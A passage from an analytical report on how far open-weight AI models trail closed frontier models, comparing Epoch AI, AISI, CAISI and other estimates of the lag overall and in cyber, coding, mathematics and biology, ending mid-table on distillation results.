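Luck probably has the opposite effect, making the lag look too long. Benchmark scores are partly due to chance, so the first model to cross a threshold tends to be one that had a good run. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early by luck. The index may have a milder form of the same problem, since the frontier is the highest of many uncertain estimates. The threshold analysis did not correct for luck, so the size of the effect is unknown.

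Faulty hosting also makes the lag look too long, particularly on private benchmarks. People who run these benchmarks may not want to send their secret questions to the model developer's servers. With an open model, they can use another host that promises not to keep the data, as the people who run FrontierMath and several other private benchmarks do. Some hosts set the model up slightly wrong, which lowers its score, and small faults are hard to detect. Some of the Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek results in Epoch AI's table came through outside hosts such as Fireworks, Together and Novita.

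The private benchmarks are also not entirely private, and the known leaks favour closed models. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath questions, and the ARC puzzles pass through closed developers' servers whenever someone tests their models. If either kind of access raised a closed model's score, that model would have crossed thresholds too early. Given this and the hosting problem, the lag on questions that no developer has seen could be shorter than the estimated 8 to 10 months.

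Developers' self-reported results could bias the measured lag in either direction, because developers of both closed and open models have reasons to choose favorable numbers and test conditions. The problem is most serious for 2023 and 2024. About 70% of the scores on GSM8K, an old set of school mathematics problems, are self-reported, and developers did not all give their models the same number of worked examples. Only 6 of the 17 benchmarks in the threshold analysis had one independent tester who ran every model in a comparable way. Epoch AI reduces the problem in its index by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are favorable to the developer.

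Missing models can also bias the result in either direction. The index requires at least four benchmark results, and DeepSeek V4-Pro had no score in May 2026, a month after its release. If it was better than K2.6, the measured lag was too long. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. The lag compares only released models, so this is not an error in the measurement, but open models' lag behind the best AI in existence is longer by however long the companies have had those models in private.

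All of these figures come from tests, and the lag on paid work may be longer. Closed developers have more business customers and learn from what those customers do, which may help their models in ways that benchmarks don't measure. There is little data to check this. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open models will struggle to keep up in specialised fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the training data is more private than in coding, but says evidence about these fields is still very limited. Researchers have not yet solved the problem of how to test a model on long, complicated professional work.

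## How the lag has changed since 2023

Open developers took about two years to match GPT-3 and more than a year to match GPT-4. They have since matched most closed models within two to ten months, depending on the test. Most of this drop in the lag had happened by January 2025, when DeepSeek released its open model R1. Researchers disagree about whether the lag has kept shrinking, held steady or grown since then.

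### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020, but let people use it only through its own interface. The first open models of that size were Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022, and BLOOM, which an international group of researchers released that July. By the dates in Epoch AI's tables, other organisations took 23 to 25 months to build an open model of the same size and kind, which is a looser test than matching a score.

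A 2024 Epoch AI study found that Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B matched the original GPT-4 in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Ben Cottier, who led the study, put the overall lag at about one year. The lag varied widely between benchmarks, and Epoch AI later gave the study's range as 5 to 22 months.

### Why Epoch AI's averages differ

In October 2025, Epoch AI published a much lower estimate, finding that open models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), which its headline rounded to three months. This period includes most of the one covered by the 2024 study, so open models speeding up can't fully explain the difference.

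The two studies nearly agree on how long open models took to match GPT-4. In the October study, DeepSeek-V2 was the first to do so, after about 14 months. The studies disagree about what happened next, because the best closed models barely improved during that period. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index, and the best closed model 15 months later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 130. SemiAnalysis attributes the slow progress mostly to OpenAI's decision to make GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter.

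When the frontier is that flat, a small difference in score moves the matching date by many months. An open model released in July 2024 would have been 16 months behind with a score of 126, but one month behind with a score of 130. Llama 3.1 405B, released that month, scores 128, just below GPT-4o, which was then ten weeks old. Epoch AI's October 2025 study counts two models as equal if the difference between their scores is not statistically significant, so it treats Llama as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama therefore closed the gap completely in this study, while in the 2024 study it was the first open model to match GPT-4, 16 months after GPT-4's release.

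Epoch AI's averaging method also gave the wait for GPT-4 less weight. The October study measured the lag at each score on the index and averaged over the scores, so GPT-4's 14 months applied only to the few points that GPT-4 had added to the frontier. The later study also includes R1, which came out after the 2024 study and scored close to OpenAI's o1, a closed model then less than two months old.

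Another Epoch AI series, which compares American and Chinese models, shows how much these choices matter. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier is closed, so Epoch AI says this gap closely resembles the one between open and closed models. Yet the 7-month average is twice the October figure.

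This is partly because the series averages over days, and a 14-month wait covers enough of them to have a large effect on the average. The series also leaves out Meta's Llama models, which are open but American, and uses a stricter rule for catching up, which requires a Chinese model to come within one point of the American one.

OpenAI's o3 shows how the one-point rule can affect the measured lag. It came out in April 2025 and scores 146.8. Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B-Thinking followed in July and scores 145.3, 1.5 points lower. Under the one-point rule, no Chinese model had caught up with o3 by mid-December, eight months after its release. But the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap heavily, so under a rule that accepts statistical ties, Qwen would probably have caught up after a little over three months.

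| Study | Period | When an open or Chinese model has caught up | Averaged over | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Up to 2024 | It matches the closed model on separate benchmarks | No single average | About 12 months, range 5 to 22 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | Its score is not significantly lower | Score levels | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, US and China | 2023 to December 2025 | Its score is within one point | Days | 7 months, range 4 to 14 |
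| Epoch AI, May 2026 | January to May 2026 | It wins in at least 5% of resampled versions | Days | 4 months |

Differences in method account for most of the movement in these figures, from 12 months down to 3.5, up to 7 and back down to 4. Epoch AI's October and May 2026 figures don't establish that the lag grew, although Epoch AI describes the May figure as slightly larger. Four months is well inside the October study's confidence interval, and one figure averages over nearly three years while the other covers five months.

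### A lag that grows and then drops

Plotted day by day, the lag forms a sawtooth pattern. It grows by one day each day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops at once.

A new closed model immediately widens the gap in points but usually doesn't change the backward-looking lag. The exception is when the best open model is level with the frontier, as Llama 3.1 405B was in Epoch AI's October study. The lag was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, and then it began to grow.

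Moonshot's releases in 2026 show that the lag can change by more than three months without any change in the underlying relationship between open and closed developers. When Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January, it was a little under six months behind closed models by the best estimates. If no other open model is counted, the lag had grown to 8.4 months by 19 April. The next day Moonshot released K2.6, and the lag fell to five months.

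If each new open model is m months behind when it comes out, and the next one arrives r months later, the lag grows from m to m + r before the next release and averages m + r/2. With m = 5 and r = 3, it would range from 5 to 8 months and average 6.5. A measurement taken just after a release would be three months lower than one taken just before the next.

Many published series measure the lag only on release days, when it is at a low point. One such series, which yaroslavvb built from the Artificial Analysis index, covers the 23 open models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open model. Its longest lag is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and its shortest is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. GLM-5.2, the newest model in the series, reached GPT-5.4's level after 3.4 months.

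The peak of 9.8 months depends heavily on the index. Three sources match DeepSeek V3 with three different closed models:

| Source of the scores | Closed model at V3's level | V3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | o1-preview, September 2024 | 3.5 months |
| SemiAnalysis' tests | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 7.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude 3 Opus, early 2024 | 9.8 months |

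Artificial Analysis rescored old models for this series on an index designed around the hard benchmarks of 2026. As yaroslavvb points out, models from 2023 get very low scores on it and their ranking is unreliable. The same problem may affect models from 2024 to a lesser degree. If V3's real lag was closer to four or seven months than to ten, the lag has fallen much less since then than this series suggests.

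### General scores in the second half of 2026

In mid-June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60. By 1 September, after Moonshot had released Kimi K3, the gap between the best open and best closed models had narrowed to three points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which reports the September scores, describes the gap as one that "resets every release cycle". On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap on 1 September was five points, or a little over four months at 14 points a year.

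On some tests, the lag looks even shorter. In August, SemiAnalysis tested K3 on a set of agentic benchmarks, in which a model writes software, searches the web or does office work over many steps. K3 scored higher than Fable 5, which had come out only about a month before K3. By this measure there was almost no lag left, but the SemiAnalysis team still preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work. They gave two reasons: Anthropic has better software, and developers can easily build training tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks.

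The three-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index didn't last either. It became 12 points in October, when the company changed its benchmarks.

In the most recent measurement, from 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. The closed-model performance it has matched therefore dates from 1 September at the latest, before the current leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out. How long open models will take to reach those two is still unknown. Like yaroslavvb, Raschka measures how long open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Compared with 2.2 months in April and 3.4 in June, 93 days (about 3.1 months) suggests no clear direction during 2026, although the two series were produced separately and may not be exactly comparable.

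Raschka also measured a lag of 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, an American open model. American open models have recently trailed Chinese ones. On a late-2026 episode of the Interconnects podcast, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert put the Chinese models four to six months behind the closed frontier and the American ones eight to nine. He said a new American release, about six months behind, was the first to come near the Chinese range. So since early 2025, the lag of the best open models has depended mostly on a few Chinese companies, whereas in 2024 it depended largely on Meta.

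### Is the lag shrinking, steady or growing?

SemiAnalysis makes the boldest case that the lag is shrinking. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a closed developer made a breakthrough that others then had to work out and copy. For each era, it measures how long open models took to match the first closed model:

| Era | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
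|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. SemiAnalysis calls the halving "remarkably consistent". It also considers whether the lag fell because closed developers now spend longer on safety testing, so that their models are already old when they come out. Longer testing doesn't explain the fall, because OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it, while Anthropic took about 114 days with the model behind Fable 5.

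Three data points are very few, and the third depends on the choice of model that starts the agentic era. SemiAnalysis chose Opus 4.5 because experts found it the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2, released the following month, scored higher on the same tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, so starting there means the lag fell from 8.5 months to 6, which is less than a halving. Each figure also measures only how long open models took to match one chosen model, and closed labs had usually released better models by then.

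Lambert holds that the lag is steady. In February 2026, after Z.ai's GLM-5 prompted another round of claims that open models were closer than ever, he wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) that the gap was holding at about six months. He thought a lag of six to nine months was most likely in the future. The steady gap surprised him because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more computing power, data and users, and many experts had expected them to widen their lead. His estimate for Chinese models in late 2026, four to six months, is close to what he said in February.

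Others think the lag has grown since R1. Ihle and colleagues' *How far behind are open models?* (May 2026) analyzed 17 benchmarks and found that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. The two sets have no benchmarks in common, so the researchers take their agreement as a sign that the trend is real. But this is only a partial check, because both sets test many of the same models. If open developers happened to have a weak year of releases, the lag would grow on both.

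An earlier post, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), supports the same conclusion with results from WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. It reports that R1 did not catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning models on these tasks, and that no open model had done so after 11 months. Tunguz (2026), an investor, sees a similar pattern on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Closed models led by a wide margin in 2023, open models kept pace with them for nearly a year after R1, and closed models pulled ahead again with GPT-5.2 and Fable 5.

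January 2025 is a difficult starting point for a trend because R1's release that month brought one of the sharpest drops in the lag on record, so almost any later average will look longer by comparison. The size of the drop also depends on the test. R1 reached o1-preview's level after 4.3 months on several benchmarks, but on SemiAnalysis' tests only the improved version of May 2025 did, and on WeirdML even that version fell short. On those last two, open models were not close to catching up in early 2025, so growth in the lag since then would be harder to see.

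The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods and skills. If the lag fell from more than a year to about four months by January 2025 and then rose slowly, it would be shorter than in 2023 but longer than when R1 was released. The result also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Doubleword's *Prediction* found a flat average of just under five months across 18 datasets, but the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other datasets it rose moderately. An index would therefore show open models catching up if it gave coding a lot of weight, and falling further behind if it gave coding little. Lambert's *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) similarly argues that treating the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities the open models have.

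The data rule out the extreme version of each reading. The lag on private benchmarks was still eight to ten months in May 2026. Had it halved every year since early 2024 on every kind of test, it would have been two or three months by then. Closed developers have not been pulling steadily out of reach either, since K3.1 Pro is only 93 days behind.

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the lag had grown by one month a year since R1, it would be less than two months longer today. A single release can change the measured lag by more than three months, as K2.6 did, and the choice between public and private benchmarks changes it by about four months. A steady lag and a slowly growing one therefore both fit the record since January 2025. Slow growth has somewhat better support on private benchmarks, which are harder to train for. The case that the lag is still shrinking quickly is weaker,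 since it rests mainly on coding and on SemiAnalysis' choice of three starting points.

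## How the lag differs between capabilities

The lag varies between skills, so an average can mislead someone who cares about only one of them. In AISI's tests, for example, the same open model was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on attacks against whole networks. The lags that matter most for safety are in dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Researchers have measured the lag in hacking fairly well but have hardly measured it in biology.

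### Short cyber tasks and simulated networks

In July 2026, AISI published its first public analysis of how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber ability. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each of which may have been the most capable open model in this field when it was released.

One part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography or web security. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 require an expert with at least ten years of it. A model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text it reads and writes) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

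The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end without help. The main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on this range was more than seven months.

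The open models were cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices. A 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. The real costs may differ because AISI did not use the developers' own hosting for the open models. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, so the open models would compare better at equal cost. One Opus 4.5 run costs as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs, but extra runs only help with steps that a model sometimes gets right.

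AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. When a model stalls, it is also unclear whether it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack, so success on one doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

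The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together later in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the same network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2, so the best open result on this network improved by six steps in that time. The assessment is preliminary and uses few benchmarks.

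### Two indexes of cyber ability

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and got nearly the same result as AISI did with its short tasks. CAISI combines many benchmarks into one score for cyber and another for all fields together, using a method like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability and to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability. The lag was therefore about four months in cyber and six overall.

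Epoch AI's figures seem to point the other way. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index made up of cybersecurity tests and found a longer lag than the four months Epoch AI reported for general ability in May. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, which put it between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April).

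Much of the disagreement comes from the date each lag is counted from. Epoch AI counted back from October, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). On that day the model was four to five months behind, and this is the figure comparable to AISI's, because AISI compares release dates. Epoch AI's general lag of four months also relies on a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. By best estimates, the general lag was six months, close to the cyber lag in October.

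A capability whose frontier moves fast can have a large gap in points but an ordinary lag. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 171 on the cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. The cyber frontier had risen from 157 to 171 in about seven months, and at that speed 11 points take five or six months. At the general index's usual pace of 14 points a year, they would take more than nine. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

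For the same reason, one cyber benchmark can be very misleading. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public test of finding flaws in software, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). On that test alone, the lag would be close to zero, but GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. It is also unclear whether the model has caught up with the April jump. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) likens its abilities to those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview scores five points higher on Epoch AI's index.

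### Coding, mathematics and visual reasoning

Estimates of the lag in coding range from almost nothing to well over four months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI then tested it on PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, so it was more than four months behind on this test.

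The gap between GLM-5.2 and newer closed models also looks much wider on PortBench, which is private. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, compared with 75% and 81% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software problems. Some of that difference arises because scores bunch together as they approach 100%. Comparing odds, the ratio of successes to failures, largely corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench, but Opus 4.8's were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both. If GLM-5.2's public score came mainly from practising on similar questions, Opus 4.8 should also have had a larger lead on PortBench. GPT-5.5 may simply be very good at rewriting programs.

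In mathematics, CAISI's tests are too easy to show a lag. CAISI used problems from three competitions for school students. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on them, and Mythos Preview's scores were within a percentage point of GLM-5.2's. Leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommends lowered scores by 5 to 10%, more than the differences between the models. The models could still differ greatly in research mathematics.

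Different companies also lead the closed frontier in different fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's Astra has a record score of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trails Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the software index, 164 to 167. An open developer that follows one company closely could therefore have a short lag in that company's best field and a longer one elsewhere.

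Epoch AI's furniture test measures visual and spatial reasoning, a skill far from both hacking and coding, using 60 photos from three IKEA builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and Epoch AI puts open models about seven months behind. If the improvement had been steady, closed models would have scored about 44% seven months before they reached 80%, so a seven-month lag can be the difference between a model that usually fails and one that usually succeeds. But with only 60 photos, luck could easily move a score by ten percentage points, or about two months of progress at that pace.

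### Biology and long autonomous tasks

There appears to be no good public measurement of the lag in dangerous biological ability. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and the model answered them more often and in more detail than American models did. But the test measures safeguards. It scores whether a model answers and how fully, not whether the answers are correct, so a model that knows very little could still do badly by giving detailed wrong answers.

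General science tests don't show how far open models lag in biology. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, covers biology, physics and chemistry. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on it, about the same as Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. But the score combines all three subjects, and answering multiple-choice questions is different from guiding a person through laboratory work. AISI says that its cyber results don't support inferences about other capabilities, so the four-month lag in hacking can't be used as an estimate of the lag in biology.

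Long autonomous tasks are better covered, but unevenly. METR, a research organisation, estimates models' time horizons, meaning how long a task they can complete. It has limited staff, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it may measure a model long after release or skip it. That makes it hard to date when open models reach a given horizon. The best closed models are also becoming harder to measure, according to the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).

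*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that on hacking tasks, GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, is 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. The frontier's time horizon has also doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so the open model can handle tasks about half as long. The best closed models in the study had horizons of a little over three hours, but GPT-5.3 Codex's rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could use up to 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed. An open model with a smaller token budget than its closed rival could therefore look several doublings worse without being any less capable.

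At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a set of multi-stage scenarios from Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks. Closed models began solving some in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* names K3, from July, as the first open model in its tests to solve one, a lag of roughly four to six months. That estimate uses a low bar, a single success, and K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest problems, which involve research on real software. By late October, GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though it still trailed the leading closed models.

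Open models trail closed ones on ordinary office work, but the lag has not been measured in months. Mantell and Stewart write that, on tasks Epoch AI took from its own work, closed models did best on well-defined ones such as coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even on those. Nobody ran the same tasks on a series of older closed models, so we can't tell when closed models were at the open models' level.

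| Capability | Source | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Cyber, combined score | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Cyber, combined score | Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months in October, 4 to 5 at launch |
| Length of hacking task | *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
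| Rewriting software, private test | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | More than 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI | Best available | About 7 months |
| All fields, combined score | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| School competition mathematics | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Tests too easy to show one |
| Dangerous biology | None | None | No good measurement |

### Did the cyber lag shrink while the general lag grew?

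AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed models in hacking by 6 to 10 months, and that the lag was 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Over a similar period, Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from about three months to four. These figures suggest that open developers narrowed the gap in hacking while falling further behind overall.

The first half of that is fairly well supported. The same institute made both cyber estimates with similar tests, so the choice of benchmarks probably doesn't explain the change. But AISI ran its 2025 evaluations internally and has published little about them, and the two ranges overlap. The newer range also leaves out V4-Pro's result on the simulated network, where it lagged by more than seven months. The narrowing looks real for the single best open model, but is less clear for open models in general.

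There is much less evidence for the second half. The rise from three months to four is within the margin of error, and in yaroslavvb's series the general lag has shortened since late 2024. The lag has grown somewhat on private benchmarks, but those are different tests from AISI's.

CAISI's assessment avoids most of these problems because it uses one method, one open model and one date for both lags. The model's cyber lag was about two months shorter than its general lag. A single model can't establish a trend, and two months is the time between two closed releases. The most likely explanation is that the cyber lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026 while the general lag stayed about the same, and that most of the apparent growth in the general lag comes from changes in method.

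### Why some lags are longer than others

One reason the lag differs is that a computer can check success at some tasks automatically. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. If a program can check the attempts, by running code or comparing a number with the right answer, a developer can run as many as its chips allow without needing customers or a panel of experts. A knowledgeable person usually has to judge a legal opinion or a research plan, which is slower and more expensive.

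GLM-5.3 may be an example of this kind of training quickly raising cyber ability. noze reports that Z.ai announced the model two months after GLM-5.2 and said that it used the same base model, with "every gain" coming from post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, while GLM-5.2 had completed none. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because post-training can also include learning from another model's outputs.

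Developers can also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces or problem sets with automatic marking. According to Lambert, the leading American labs pay very large sums for new ones, and trailing labs, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. If so, part of the lag in a skill is the time it takes for its training environments to become cheap. Lambert expects Chinese labs to keep up wherever somebody can build an environment that resembles a well-known benchmark.

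User data probably matters more in work that a program can't mark, such as law or accounting, where developers also have fewer public examples to train on. If its contracts allow it, a closed developer can learn which drafts its business customers accept and which they rewrite. An open developer whose model runs on other people's computers never sees those corrections. Open models perform poorly on Epoch AI's office tasks, as this explanation would predict, but those tasks are also long and hard to mark automatically, so the result doesn't show how much user data matters.

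Developers also work on the skills that people use to compare them. Lambert assumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones because they want to be seen close behind the leaders, but he still considers their models strong. He lists WeirdML and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 as unusual tests where open models are very far behind, but also lists many other obscure tests where they do unexpectedly well. If a focus on benchmarks fully explained open models' strong results, they should do badly on nearly all obscure tests.

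The lag on long tasks needs a different explanation. Irregular concluded that K3 had most of the basic cyber knowledge it needed, and that it lagged mainly in how reliably and efficiently it could sustain a long operation. Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If every step of a 32-step task succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of finishing is p³². A 99% success rate per step gives a 72% chance of finishing, while 95% gives only 19%. By this rough calculation, K3's one success in ten corresponds to a success rate of about 93% per step, and the best closed models' six or seven in ten corresponds to nearly 99%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.

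This multiplication accounts for large gaps in scores, but it doesn't by itself lengthen the lag. Older closed models had to complete the same 32 steps, and an open model with their reliability would get just as far. For the lag to be longer on networks than on short tasks, open developers must be slower to make their models reliable over long runs. A plausible reason is that training models on long tasks takes far more computing, which open developers have less of. A full run on AISI's network can use 40 times as many tokens as one attempt at a short task.

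The published lags may also understate the lag across everything that models do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Those tasks are also the easiest for open developers to train on, so the lag is likely to be shortest where researchers have measured it best.

### A separate lag for each capability

To account for these differences, the fixed-lag formula becomes O_d(t) = F_d(t − L_d), where L_d is the lag in capability d. If the causal premise holds, a speed-up in one capability reaches open models after that capability's lag. For example, if the cyber frontier began improving faster in January on both short tasks and whole networks, then by AISI's figures for GLM-5.2, open models would start improving faster on short tasks in May and on whole networks in August.

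Faster progress in one capability is easy to miss in a general index. If cyber made up a quarter of an index and the frontier's progress in cyber became 50% faster, the whole index would rise only about 12% faster, assuming all its parts had been rising at the same rate. Someone watching for danger would see the change sooner in a separate cyber index.

Capabilities also affect one another, which the formula leaves out. Z.ai titled its announcement "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", and good programmers have many of the skills that hacking requires. An open developer that only wants to match closed models at coding, for commercial reasons, may also make its models much better at hacking. The lag in a dangerous capability such as hacking may therefore depend on how closely open developers follow the frontier in a harmless one such as coding.

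When a harmful task needs several skills, an open model can do it alone only once it has all of them. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyber tasks but couldn't carry out a whole network attack as well as closed models released around the same time as Opus 4.6. But a skilled person could plan the operation and give the model only the short tasks, in which case the relevant lag would be closer to four months than to seven.

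## How frontier advances reach the developers of open models

When a closed company makes an advance, open developers can work out the method, train on the new model's outputs, or buy similar training material. They then need their own chips and researchers to build a model, and somebody has to decide to publish the weights. A faster frontier speeds up only some of these steps.

### Working out the method

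Closed developers keep most of their methods secret, but selling a model reveals that its method works. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, but several other labs had reasoning models within months. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one lab breaks through, others know that it can be done and put in the effort. Followers may also need less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1.

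A follower can reconstruct much of a system from a rough description, as an example from biology shows. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing as training AlphaFold 2.

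A follower that understood an innovation on the day of its release would still need a new training run, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. Most followers also need experiments to find out what works. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't just copy complete training recipes.

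An improved model can take less than three months, however. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 by giving the same base model more post-training. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched performance that a closed model had reached only 93 days earlier. If Moonshot had begun a full training run after seeing the closed model, it would have had almost no time for experiments. Presumably it was already working on the same ideas, or changed only the later stages of training.

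How much open developers can learn this way depends on the kind of advance. If a closed lab discovers a new technique, open developers can copy it, and faster discoveries give them more to copy. If the lab simply trains a bigger model on more chips, they learn only that bigger models are still worth the money. Ideas also flow the other way, since closed labs read open developers' papers and can study their models. Researchers who change employers carry methods in both directions.

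### Training on a closed model's outputs

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The term originally referred only to training a smaller model on the probabilities that a larger one assigned to every possible next token. Closed developers don't reveal those probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the generated text.

DeepSeek demonstrated the technique with its own model. It trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI gives the results, with size measured in active weights, the ones a model uses for each token:

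| Model | Active weights | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
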